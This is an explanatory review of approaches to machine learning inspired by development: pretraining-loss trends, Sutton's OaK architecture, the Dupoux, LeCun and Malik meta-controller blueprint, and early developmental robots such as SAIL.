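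They explained fast learning in a similar way, as the result of slow learning. Suppose a network trains on thousands of small puzzles, each of which shows one example of each of several unfamiliar characters and asks which character a new drawing matches. Training adjusts the weights a little after each puzzle, and eventually the network can solve a new puzzle from a single example of each character because it has learned how to use examples. Researchers call this meta-learning. Hansen and colleagues suggested applying it to tasks that are common in human culture, such as following written instructions or responding to a teacher's comments. Supervised fine-tuning now gives language models practice at similar tasks.

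The commentary relied on hope as much as on results. Its authors conceded that most networks of the time learned every task from scratch, and they expected progress to be slow. They also attributed human learning partly to the "richly-structured learning environments" of culture and education. Their argument therefore moves some of the structure from the learner to its environment, which somebody has to build if the learner is a machine.

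Pretraining on text is an extreme version of their proposal. To predict the next word of a physics textbook, a chess commentary or an argument between two characters in a novel, a network has to learn something about each subject. It does this with a single objective and no list of tasks.

### What the pretraining record shows

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published new evidence for this view in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. To show how that process has advanced, he released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

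The measure is the loss from the first stage of training, averaged over text that the model has not seen. OpenAI calls this average log-perplexity and measures it on its own source code. A value of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 37%, since $e^{-0.99} \approx 0.37$. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, lists the values and the abilities that Pachocki connects with them:

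| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | at least 45% | large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |

The improvement has recently sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's value to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

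If these figures are right, a single general objective is still producing new abilities, and nobody had to design a module for cybersecurity or for proofs. The record is much less useful for predicting which abilities will come next. Pachocki expects more to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but he doesn't know what they will be, and nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the sharp bend in the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort the comparison. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small. A more ordinary explanation, from a comment on the LessWrong forum (gw,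 2026, *gw's Shortform*), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then benefited all at once from two years of accumulated research and spare computing power. The curve would then show a company catching up, and the steep part might not last.

Pretraining loss also leaves out the last stage of training. Kaplan (2026) shows in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss of Anthropic's models has been falling too, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from one larger model,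 so almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that capability scores still rose among open-weight models with equal perplexity, about half as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%).

This doesn't weaken the scaling position, since reinforcement learning is also a general method that improves with computation. But "scale" describes what happened only loosely. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions decisions such as how much code to put in the training mix, and gw's explanation depends on two years of research by people. All of this took human insight, but the insight was about how to train a predictor, and hardly any of it came from studies of children.

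### Open problems and easy questions

The most striking evidence in 2026 came from mathematics. Pachocki says that solutions to long-standing open problems appeared one after another in a single company chat thread soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. The year's results included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and computer-checked progress by AI systems on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Gopnik's remark that large models are "terrible" at thinking of something new no longer holds for mathematics.

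Mathematics suits these methods unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can train on a reliable reward, and a wrong attempt breaks nothing. Mathematicians had also posed the problems long before any model worked on them. These results are strong evidence that general methods can make discoveries, but weaker evidence about whether such methods lead a learner to choose its own questions, the ability Oudeyer thought Lake's group had neglected.

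The same models make mistakes that few people would expect of them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They collected seed questions that at least one leading model had got wrong in one of four attempts, and kept only those that at least three of four people had answered correctly without tools. For each seed question they wrote three variants, which renamed things or changed the layout but tested the same skill. A seed question and its variants form a family.

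On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Kelly and colleagues also used a much stricter measure, which credits a model with a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes were scattered at random, it would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a limited number of questions that the models repeatedly get wrong, and the models are very reliable on the rest.

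Most of the weak spots involve visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models that take both images and text. These results fit the idea that children learn something from their early months of watching and handling objects that a mostly verbal education doesn't give them. However, a lack of the right training images could produce the same errors.

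People also make mistakes on these questions. Individual volunteers got 90.8% of the final seed questions right, and all four volunteers were right on only 86 of the 136. No volunteer was asked to answer the same family of questions 16 times. The comparison with people is therefore less damaging to the models than the test's name suggests, though the human mistakes may come from carelessness, while the models' mistakes recur on the same kinds of question.

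Defenders of scaling have a better reply, based on how the test was made. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in spring and summer because the models of that time sometimes failed them. By November, newer models were getting nearly all of them right on a single try, and the researchers report no new vision design behind the improvement. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, since a model that happened to miss a question once in four attempts will often get it right the next time. But if the rest comes from better training, then better training could also fix the remaining errors. Extra reasoning had only a weak effect, which suggests that the improvement would have to come from training on images rather than from longer thinking.

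### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton doesn't think the recent record vindicates his essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In the podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, from Sequoia Capital, the host calls the essay "the bible of the field", yet Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He ends the essay by asking for agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on a huge amount of human writing contains much of what people have discovered. People who do see a vindication can answer that nobody wrote this knowledge into the model by hand, and that the year's proofs were not in its training data.

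Sutton's deeper objection comes from what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting. Training on thousands of toy boxes would teach a model how levers usually work, but no training set can include every fault in every box in every home, such as a lever that sticks in damp weather. A learner that keeps learning only needs to get the boxes in front of it right. Sutton therefore finds the phrase "continual learning" odd, since in his view "all learning is continual". He and Javed also call synthetic data, which a model or simulator generates for training, "a big mistake".

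Sutton therefore rejects both the pretrained model and the idea of giving a machine the contents of a human mind. Even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics count for him as facts about one particular world, which an agent should find out for itself. He described his alternative at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, a news report in Chinese, describes the talk. The agent gets only observations and rewards, and the only thing it can do is act. The architecture is called OaK, for Options and Knowledge, and it works roughly like this:

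1. *Features.* The agent learns to pick out features of its situation, such as whether the light on the toy box is on. Engineers don't give it a list.
2. *Subproblems.* For each feature that matters to it, the agent sets itself the problem of bringing that feature about. One subproblem would be to get the light on.
3. *Options.* The agent learns a skill that solves each subproblem. In reinforcement learning such a skill is called an option, and it consists of a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. Here the agent reaches for the lever, presses it, and stops when the light comes on.
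4. *Models.* The agent learns what each option leads to: how much reward it brings along the way and what situation it ends in.
5. *Planning.* The agent compares whole options by their predicted results and picks the best. What it learns by acting and planning helps it to find better features, and the cycle continues.

The fourth and fifth steps allow an agent to plan in large jumps. Standard reinforcement learning theory gives the value of a situation $s$ as

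$$v(s) = \max_{o}\Big[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, v(s') \Big]$$

where $o$ is an option, $r(s,o)$ is the discounted reward the agent expects while the option runs, and $p(s' \mid s,o)$ is the chance that the option ends in situation $s'$, made smaller the longer the option takes. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Getting the light on takes five steps, brings no reward on the way, and leads to a situation worth 10. Fetching a ball takes two steps, also without reward, and leads to a situation worth 6. The first option is worth $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$ and the second $0.9^2 \times 6 \approx 4.9$, so the agent goes for the light. It has compared the two plans without imagining a single movement of its arm.

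Sutton thinks AI companies have misunderstood what a world model is for, because many of them build detailed simulators of low-level physics. He wants a model to hold much higher-level knowledge, such as whether taking a particular job would make you happy.

OaK looks much like the developmental programme of 2000. Its designer doesn't know what tasks the agent will face, as in Weng's formula for a newborn machine, and the agent sets its own problems, as Oudeyer wanted. It is also integrated, because the features determine which skills the agent learns, and the skills determine what it can plan. Sutton disagrees with Oudeyer more about where the design should come from than about whether the parts should work together. OaK makes no special provision for a teacher, a human-like body or a desire for company, and everything in it serves a single reward. Raz and Saxe left open whether one general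 objective might explain all of a baby's motives, and Sutton has in effect bet that a machine needs only one.

Sutton said in Shanghai that OaK closes its loop in theory, but that he could not yet implement it, and that artificial general intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away. The same week he and Javed announced a company, Oak Lab, to work towards it. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns something new loses what it learned before. Sutton calls it "totally curable". The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

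### What would count against them

Both branches object to designing machines from psychology, for somewhat different reasons. Developers who trust in scale can say that it's unnecessary. If training a predictor has already produced conversation, programming and proofs, it may well produce whatever attention, memory and curiosity a machine needs, and engineers could spend their time on training instead of designing these separately. Sutton thinks it is also harmful, because people know little about how their own minds work, and a design based on that knowledge will limit the machine from the start and keep it from using the computation that becomes available later.

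Sutton's argument is hard to test because he says that human knowledge always helps in the short term. If researchers show that a robot learns faster with a system copied from infants, he can accept the result and say that the advantage won't last. An experiment with one computing budget can't settle that, so researchers would need to compare the infant-based system with a general method over a wide range of budgets. Sutton would be right if, for example, the infant-based system scored 60 against the general method's 50 on a small budget, but 70 against 75 on one a hundred times larger. If its lead stayed the same or grew, he would be wrong, at least about that system.

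The case for pretraining and reinforcement learning would be weaker if loss kept falling while the same visual mistakes persisted, or if loss leveled off and more reinforcement learning failed to make up for it. It would also be weaker if people always had to find the gaps in a model's skills, as the K2-Horizon developers did when they noticed that their models couldn't handle some tool formats and chose new data. A model that found its own gaps and chose its own data, for all kinds of skill, would resolve much of Oudeyer's complaint. Networks trained on about as much data as a child gets are another test, because they show how much of the success depends on having far more text than any child hears.

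Sutton's proposal could fail in other ways. Language models might gain the ability to learn in use from a fairly small addition, leaving little reason to start again from raw experience. Or agents built on OaK might master simple worlds and then stop improving, however much computation they get, because they lack something that evolution gave to animals. Newborns' preference for faces, for instance, looks like built-in content. Sutton could reply that evolution is itself a long search, so the preference was discovered, not designed. But that search took hundreds of millions of years, and an agent that had to repeat much of it would be of little practical use. Given his estimate of 5 to 20 years, a lack of results by 2031 would be little evidence against his proposal.

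## A proposed architecture that chooses its own way of learning

Unlike Sutton's OaK, the design that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik published in March 2026 allows for teachers, bodies and several motives. Its central part chooses when the system should watch, act or review its memories, which AI developers now decide themselves.

LeCun had sketched a forerunner when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules, including a short-term memory and a world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, often given an action. Another module, the configurator, prepares the rest for the task at hand, but LeCun left open how to build or train it. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), which Dupoux wrote with Pascale Fung and many others, then divided learning algorithms into those that learn by observation and those that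 learn by action. The 2026 paper adds a controller that switches between the two. Its authors had discussed the ideas at a New York workshop whose participants included Alison Gopnik, Brenden Lake and Linda Smith.

### What people still do for the machine

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik think current AI lacks three abilities that are common among animals: selecting its own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well it is doing. Engineers do all three for it. They find and filter the data, write the training recipe, set the order of its stages, watch the test scores, and adjust the recipe when the scores are poor, as the K2-Horizon developers did when their small models kept repeating themselves. Dupoux and his colleagues remark that AI already has a controller of learning, which consists of "research scientists, engineers, and students".

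They see three obstacles to having the machine do the engineers' job. Self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning developed in separate research communities, no existing architecture automates the whole job, and the necessary parts depend on one another so heavily that they would have to be built together.

The diagnosis is right that people decide how models are trained, although software has begun to make some of these decisions. *AI Training Manager* (2026), for example, describes a controller that monitors a training run and corrects it within set bounds. The proposal also acknowledges models that adapt in use, but treats such methods as small variations on a rigid system.

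### Learning by watching and learning by doing

System A learns by observation. It includes the self-supervised learning that produces today's base models, and it can discover features at several levels, from edges in an image up to categories such as "toy". It works well with very large datasets, but it depends on whatever data it receives. System B learns by acting, so its data come from the real consequences of its actions, but it works poorly when there are many possible actions.

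A can reduce that difficulty for B by providing a smaller set of actions. A robot arm with seven joints, each of which can turn either way or stay still, has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ possible commands at each moment and about ten billion sequences of three commands. If A has watched enough video to pick out four useful actions, such as press, pull, lift and turn, B has only $4^3 = 64$ sequences to consider. A's world model can also let B test a sequence in simulation before moving. Programs such as MuZero and Dreamer already combine a learned model with planning in this way, and reach superhuman play in some games. A's prediction errors can also serve as a reward for exploring. This reward shrinks as A's predictions improve, so B turns to using what it has learned.

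B helps A by getting better data. In active self-supervised learning, B moves the eyes, head or hands towards whatever A predicts badly or is learning quickly. B can also help by accident. A toddler trying to get a ball from under the sofa learns how half-hidden objects look. Her own movements also give her reliable information about what caused each change in what she sees.

Imitation is the proposal's main example of why a learner must switch between the two systems, because it needs both. When the toddler watches an older child press the lever, A has to work out the action from a view of somebody else's arm. B then has to produce it with a shorter arm and a weaker finger, which roboticists call the retargeting problem. She can copy the movement itself or find her own way to the same result. If her first attempt fails, she may need to look again. Robot makers often avoid the retargeting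 problem through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot's own body and so supplies the right motor commands, but somebody then has to steer it through each new skill.

### System M

Meta-control is the process that decides when and how the other parts of a system learn, plan or act, and the authors call their meta-controller System M. They compare it to the controller in a certain kind of computer network, which sets the routes but carries none of the traffic. M doesn't process images or motor commands. It receives a few measurements of the learner's own condition, and opens or closes the connections among A, B and an episodic memory. The paper writes it as a policy,

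$$\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$$

where $s^m$ is a meta-state, the current set of measurements, and $a^m$ is a meta-action. In ordinary reinforcement learning the policy chooses an action from the state of the world, whereas this one chooses a way of learning or acting from the state of the learner. A meta-action can connect or disconnect an input, put A or B into learning mode or into inference mode (using what it knows without changing it), set a target or an internal reward, or call up stored experiences.

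The measurements come in three types. Epistemic signals concern the learner's knowledge, species-specific signals mark situations that evolution has equipped an animal to notice, and somatic signals come from the body. The authors collected cases in which such signals appear to change what people and animals attend to, how strongly they learn, or what mode they are in:

| Type | Signal | Effect |
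|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | uncertainty | infants and monkeys stop relying on what they know |
| Species-specific | direct gaze, pointing, a high-pitched voice | infants attend more, learn faster, and generalise instead of memorising |
| Somatic | pain | animals drop their plans, react at once, and can learn from a single event |
| Somatic | sleep | animals shut out the senses and replay memories |

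Many of these signals take little computation. According to the paper, a newborn's preference for faces is a preference for a dark T-shaped pattern on a white background, which a very small circuit could detect.

A and B keep learning throughout life, but M does not. In the proposed architecture, M's core is a "hardwired" table, produced by evolution, that gives the response to each condition.

### The toddler and the toy box

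The paper leaves the detailed wiring for later work, so applying it to the toddler with the lever and the light takes some guesswork. Here is one version that uses only signals and connections of the kinds its authors list:

| What she does | Signal | Path that M opens | What she learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stares at the box | novelty (epistemic) | eyes to A, with A in learning mode | A: what the box and its parts look like |
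| Pulls at what sticks out | falling prediction error (epistemic) | results of B's movements to A, and A's progress back to B as reward | A: what each pull does; B: how to grip and pull |
| Watches an older child who catches her eye and presses the lever | direct gaze (species-specific) | sight of the other child to A, with B's hands idle | A: that pressing the lever brings on the light |
| Tries it herself | uncertainty about her own press (epistemic) | the action that A inferred to B, as a target | B: how to press with her own finger |
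| Asks what it does and listens | remaining uncertainty, and trust in the adult (epistemic) | the adult's words to A, with a strong learning rate | A: a fact, from one hearing |
| Sleeps | tiredness (somatic) | episodic memory to A and B, with senses and muscles off | A and B: a firmer version of the day's lessons |
| Goes straight for the lever next morning | confidence (epistemic) | eyes to A and A to B, both in inference mode | very little |

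The toddler switches from exploring to imitating without being told to. The older child's glance triggers the switch because M has an entry for that cue. Today, an engineer building the same sequence would collect images of boxes, train a vision model, record demonstrations, train a policy on them and schedule a final round of consolidation.

The table simplifies the day, because each row has only one or two signals. A real toddler may be curious, hungry and tired at once, with two people talking to her. Even ten on/off signals give 1,024 combinations, and M needs some rule that covers them all. Pain seems to override other signals, but curiosity and hunger have no obvious ranking. Raz and Saxe had to leave open how infants resolve conflicts between motives, and the blueprint doesn't specify how to resolve them either.

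### Where attention, memory and motivation sit

One of M's functions is selective attention, which the paper calls input selection. M determines which streams reach A and B, and B carries out part of this selection by turning the head or eyes. A might use transformer attention internally, but that would be a separate operation.

The architecture stores memories in two places. The weights of A and B hold general knowledge and skills, and the episodic store keeps particular experiences that M can replay for further learning. The diagram shows no separate working memory, whereas LeCun's 2022 design had a short-term memory module.

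In the 2026 design, motivation comes from the signals that M monitors and the internal rewards that it gives to B, with no separate module. Curiosity, for instance, is A's learning progress, which M passes to B as a reward. The 2022 design had a motivation module, which computed the agent's discomfort from built-in rules that training could not change.

This arrangement has the kind of coupling that Oudeyer asked for. A's errors change M's routing, the routing changes what B does, and B's actions change the data from which A learns. The blueprint does not commit to the strong reading, in which the order of development comes from this interaction alone. It also includes critical periods, the stretches of childhood in which a particular ability is unusually easy to learn, and compares them to a schedule of learning rates. Someone who built the system could remove this timetable and see whether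 skills still arrived in the same order.

### An evolutionary loop around a childhood

The three systems are hard to start because each relies on the others. A needs the data that B's actions produce, B needs A's perception to act sensibly, and M needs error signals that mean something, which A and B can't give until they have learned a little. Animals don't face this problem from nothing, since they inherit a nervous system that already works to some degree. The authors therefore propose two loops, one for development and one for evolution:

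$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad A_0, B_0, M = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, Env)$$

Here $\phi$ represents the genes, which $\mathrm{Init}$ uses to build a newborn agent with initial systems $A_0$ and $B_0$ and a controller $M$. In the inner loop, the agent lives through $K$ steps in an environment $Env$, and at each step $\mathrm{Update}$ changes A and B as M directs. M has no index $i$ because it stays the same for life. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is computed over the agent's whole life, and the outer loop searches for the genes that minimize it.

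Engineers would write only the loss and the environments. The outer loop would find everything else, including the learning rules, the starting weights and the order in which experiences become available. This partly answers Sutton's objection, since nobody would copy a face detector or a preference for novelty from psychology. But an outer loop that started from very little might take impractically long to find such things, which is also a concern with Sutton's own approach.

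The outer loop needs a great deal of computation because a whole childhood gives it just one data point. Training is expected to take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own. For illustration, suppose one childhood takes one hour on one GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. A million childhoods would then take a million GPU-hours, or about 114 GPU-years. A company with 10,000 GPUs could finish in a little over four days.

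One GPU-hour per simulated childhood is very optimistic. In an interview reported in November 2026 by DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, LeCun estimated that a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four. Fitting those hours into one would mean simulating the child's world, and doing all her learning, 16,000 times faster than real time. In real time, with one GPU per child, a million childhoods would take about 1.8 million GPU-years.

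An earlier project on a much smaller problem shows how much computing an outer loop can take. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used one to learn an optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights and one ingredient of $\mathrm{Update}$. This took about 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips, or roughly 333 TPU-years. They reported that VeLO trained networks much faster than standard optimizers and needed no tuning, but a later evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), disputed both claims. One part of the method does support the new proposal. VeLO was trained on small problems first and larger ones later, which improved its performance on unfamiliar problems. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik suggest a similar "Evolutionary Curriculum", in which the simulated worlds gradually become more varied and less predictable so that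 A, B and M can improve together.

### How to test for autonomous learning

The proposal includes two kinds of test, on the view that tests of particular tasks become less informative as agents become more general. Unit tests would examine each part alone. A should recognise new things after little data, B should adapt to a new task within a few attempts even when rewards are rare, and M should switch efficiently between modes when the surroundings keep changing. Tests of M would also check for more advanced ways of learning, such as learning from what others communicate or from imagined events. Integration tests would compare the whole system's speed of learning with a person's, by counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game and the hours of speech it must hear to reach a child's level in a language.

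Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, gives the fullest published reply. He agrees that people manage AI's learning from outside, but argues that these tests couldn't show that a system was managing its own learning. A network with frozen weights might master a new game in as few attempts as a person because it had trained on thousands of similar games. The test would record only the number of attempts, so it would not reveal the difference. It also would not distinguish a system that changed modes by itself from one whose engineer had scheduled the changes.

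Kalaitzidis proposes testing the learner by interfering with it. An experimenter could cut or scramble the feedback from its actions, as if someone had secretly disconnected a lever from the light it controls, and check whether its learning changed. Experimenters could also vary the task, the surroundings and the social setting in ways developers could not have anticipated during training, or compare the system with a copy whose data and learning modes an outside program controls. Kalaitzidis suggests using large open-world video games for these tests, but warns that developers would start training their systems for any such game if they competed on its score.

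The comparison with an externally controlled copy is the most useful of these ideas because it amounts to an ablation of M. If the copy learns just as well, the system gained nothing by choosing for itself. His criticism applies less well to the language test, because that test limits the total amount of data. If the testers count prior reading, a model that has read trillions of words fails the test, however few hours of speech it needs afterwards.

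Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Kalaitzidis holds that B learns from stored experience and not from live contact with its environment, yet the environment is one of the inputs to $\mathrm{Update}$. He also notes that the paper draws on traditions in psychology that treat competence as something a person has only in a particular setting, among particular people and tools. He concedes that those traditions undermine the idea of a single autonomous learner, which would count against his own tests as much as the paper's.

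### Should the controller itself learn?

His strongest objection is to the fixed M. A system with a permanent table can switch among the modes it was born with, but it can't change its reasons for switching. People seem to change theirs, for example when a student discovers that testing herself works better than rereading. The paper admits that a fixed M may look extreme, given that people learn how to learn at school. It answers that a fixed M can route a teacher's words into A and B and rerun imagined events as practice, so that new strategies end up in A and B while the switching rules stay the same.

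Some recent work fits that answer. *When to Plan* (2026) trained a small controller to choose between reacting at once and planning ahead. The controller beat every fixed strategy, such as always planning to a medium depth, in all five environments tested. This supports having a controller, but not one that keeps learning, because the controller was compared only with strategies that never switch. A policy that learns during training and then stays fixed would also be close to what the outer loop is supposed to produce. *AutoHebb* (2026) comes closer still to the two-loop scheme, on a small scale. Its outer loop sets the permanent weights of a control network, which then regulates how the changeable connections of a main network learn within each episode.

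Unlike the blueprint, *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* (2026) gives a language-model agent a controller that keeps learning from the results of its tasks. The controller estimates the reward for each possible meta-action as a weighted sum of the entries in the meta-state. To choose, it randomly draws a plausible set of weights for each meta-action, takes the meta-action with the highest resulting estimate, and corrects its estimate for that meta-action when the reward arrives. This method, Thompson sampling, makes it try uncertain options occasionally and settle on good ones as evidence accumulates. A forgetting factor lets old evidence fade if conditions change. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people come to regulate their own thinking, likewise concludes that AI systems should be able to learn this kind of control. In its account, a strategy that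 at first takes deliberate effort becomes quick and automatic with practice.

Another difficulty is how simple M's signals can be. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) examined when people watch someone else and when they get on with a task. The best-fitting model assumed that people reason about what the other person wants and weigh the benefits of watching against its drawbacks. Its agreement with the number of steps people spent observing was 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, while three models that lacked one or both of these features reached 0.21 at most. A glance or a feeling of uncertainty alone would therefore be a poor guide to when people watch. M could still be simple if A did the reasoning and passed on the result as one signal, such as how much there is to learn from this person now, but much of the intelligence in the switching would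 then lie in A.

A fixed M might still work, because a permanent rule can handle a great deal if the signals are good enough. A controller that learns also needs some rule for learning, such as Thompson sampling, which doesn't change. The practical question is how much of the controller should stay fixed. An experiment could compare fixed and learned controllers within the same system, but no one has built such a system.

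### How much of it exists

Nobody has built the whole system. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik call it a blueprint and a conceptual sketch, and they point to existing research on isolated pieces of M, such as programs that replay their most surprising experiences more often. The design has begun to circulate among engineers. For example, *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the three-part division in discussing how to coordinate software agents.

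In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026), an independent researcher, describes an addition to a transformer that is meant to let it train on one kind of text after another without forgetting the earlier kinds. He then adds a control layer that uses only signals the network already computes, and claims that the result is the first working version of Systems A and M at the scale of a language model. In a model of about 398 million parameters that trained on three kinds of text in turn, the control layer removed 81% of the forgetting that the first addition left, and the model ended up only about 1% worse on the earlier kinds. However, the system has no System B and learns only from text. Ganguli also has not disclosed how the mechanism works, so other researchers can't check from the paper which part does what. At most, the experiment shows a network regulating its own training in a sequence that a person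 had chosen.

The authors think fully autonomous learning across a broad range of situations is "probably decades away". They wrote this in March 2026, before most of the year's mathematical discoveries, and AI has often advanced faster than forecast. But people still organised the training of the systems that made those discoveries, so the discoveries are little evidence of how soon a machine could organise its own. Success in simpler settings could come much earlier. The authors compare their proposal to adaptive control, the branch of engineering that builds controllers which adjust themselves as conditions change, and say the same principles could apply to systems in simple environments.

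They also see a conflict between adaptability and controllability. The more freely a system explores and chooses what to learn, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to its makers' goals. Its internal rewards could also mislead it. Animals follow stand-ins for reproductive success, such as pleasure and play, which sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm, and a machine driven by curiosity might go wrong in a similar way. The authors suggest auditing M and keeping the ability to intervene in it or restrict it. A fixed M would make that easier because inspectors could examine its rules before the system is switched on, whereas they would have to keep checking a controller that learns in use, as in *Evolving Memory*.

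## Robots and programs that combined several systems

Engineers have combined learning, memory, attention and motivation in working robots and programs since the 1990s, though nobody has built the machine that Dupoux, LeCun and Malik describe. Few of these engineers ran ablations, which could have shown whether the combination matters.

### SAIL, one program for four tasks

Juyang Weng's group at Michigan State University began work in 1996 on SAIL, one of the two robots that the 2001 *Science* article gave as examples of autonomous mental development. SAIL was about the size of a person and rode on a wheelchair base, with two cameras, a six-jointed arm and 32 touch sensors. Michigan State University's *The Developmental Approach to Natural and Artificial Intelligence* describes the group's unusual training rule as keeping the skull closed. A teacher may not take parts out of the robot's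 "brain", train them separately and wire them together again, but has to teach through the robot's sensors and limbs, as a parent teaches a child.

Weng and Hwang describe in *From Neural Networks to the Brain* how the robot, SAIL, learned under this rule. About ten times a second, its program combined the camera images with a record of what the robot had just seen and done, looked up the most similar situation in long-term memory, and repeated the action stored with it. The memory was a tree whose first branches split situations into a few coarse groups and whose later branches split them more finely, so the program could find a match in a few steps even after a lot of experience. When a teacher made the robot do something that the program had not retrieved from memory, the program added a new entry. A reflex for following moving objects took control only when the program found no action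 in memory.

SAIL first learned to get around a building from teachers who steered it by pressing sensors on its shoulders. It usually needed one trip to learn a straight stretch of corridor and about ten to learn a corner. After ten laps of the floor it could drive itself around, with occasional mistakes at five places where daylight from tall windows overwhelmed its cameras.

The same program, unchanged, then learned three linked tasks in a laboratory. The robot had to find a familiar object, turn its eyes and arm to face it, and push the arm forward, a movement that developmental psychologists call pre-reaching. A teacher used the touch sensors to pull the robot's eyes towards the object, then pressed another sensor to send the arm out. After three rounds of training, the robot reliably brought the object to the centre of its view.

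Weng and Hwang argue that working memory was essential here. The camera image just before the object reaches the centre looks almost the same as the image when it gets there, but the robot must keep turning in the first case and stop in the second. They say it could tell the two apart only because its input included its own last movement. This is plausible, but they report no run without that input, which they could easily have tried on the sensor data they had recorded and replayed offline to measure speed and memory use. They also say that the later tasks are much harder to learn without the earlier ones, but again report no comparison.

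Weng's group classified SAIL's program as unable to select from its context or sense its own internal actions. The group's next design, SASE, was meant to include internal sensing and action. The university's page lists SASE and SAIL's learning tree under the heading of SAIL and Dav, a humanoid robot that the group started in 1999. From 2005 the group turned to networks modelled on the cortex.

### A common map for eyes and hand

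A group at Aberystwyth University in Wales built separate modules that exchange information through a common map. Hülse, McBride and Lee's *Developmental robotics architecture for active vision and reaching* describes a robot with a movable camera and an arm over a table of coloured objects. Each object's place on the map is the pair of motor settings that points the camera at it. The arm uses the same map, so the robot needs no external coordinate system.

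When the camera has looked at an object, the program keeps its place in a spatial memory for up to 20 seconds. It links that place to what it found there, such as the colour of the object, the arm position that reaches it and, after a grasp, whether it was hard or soft. These memories then affect where the robot looks next. The program gives every visible place $p$ a value and turns the camera to the highest:

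$$f(p) = s - \Big(1 - \frac{a}{M}\Big)\cdot\frac{H+1}{E+1}$$

Here $s$ is how brightly coloured the place looks, from 0 to 1, $a$ is the number of seconds since the robot last looked there, and $M$ is the 20-second limit. The engineers use $E$ to make a kind of object attractive and $H$ to make it unattractive. Suppose the robot looked at an object with $s = 0.8$ ten seconds ago. If $E$ and $H$ are both 0, the object's value is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$, so the robot will probably look at something new. If the engineers set $E$ to 9 so that the robot seeks out such objects, the value is 0.75. If they instead set $H$ to 9 so that it avoids them, the value is −4.2, and it stays below zero for about another eight seconds.

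In one test the robot had two hard red balls and two soft blue ones, and the researchers set it to prefer hard objects. Without a link between touch and colour, it picked up more blue balls, which stood out slightly more in its camera images. With the link, it learned that red objects were hard and picked up more of them. In another test the researchers made objects on one side of the arm attractive or unattractive, and the robot's glances shifted accordingly.

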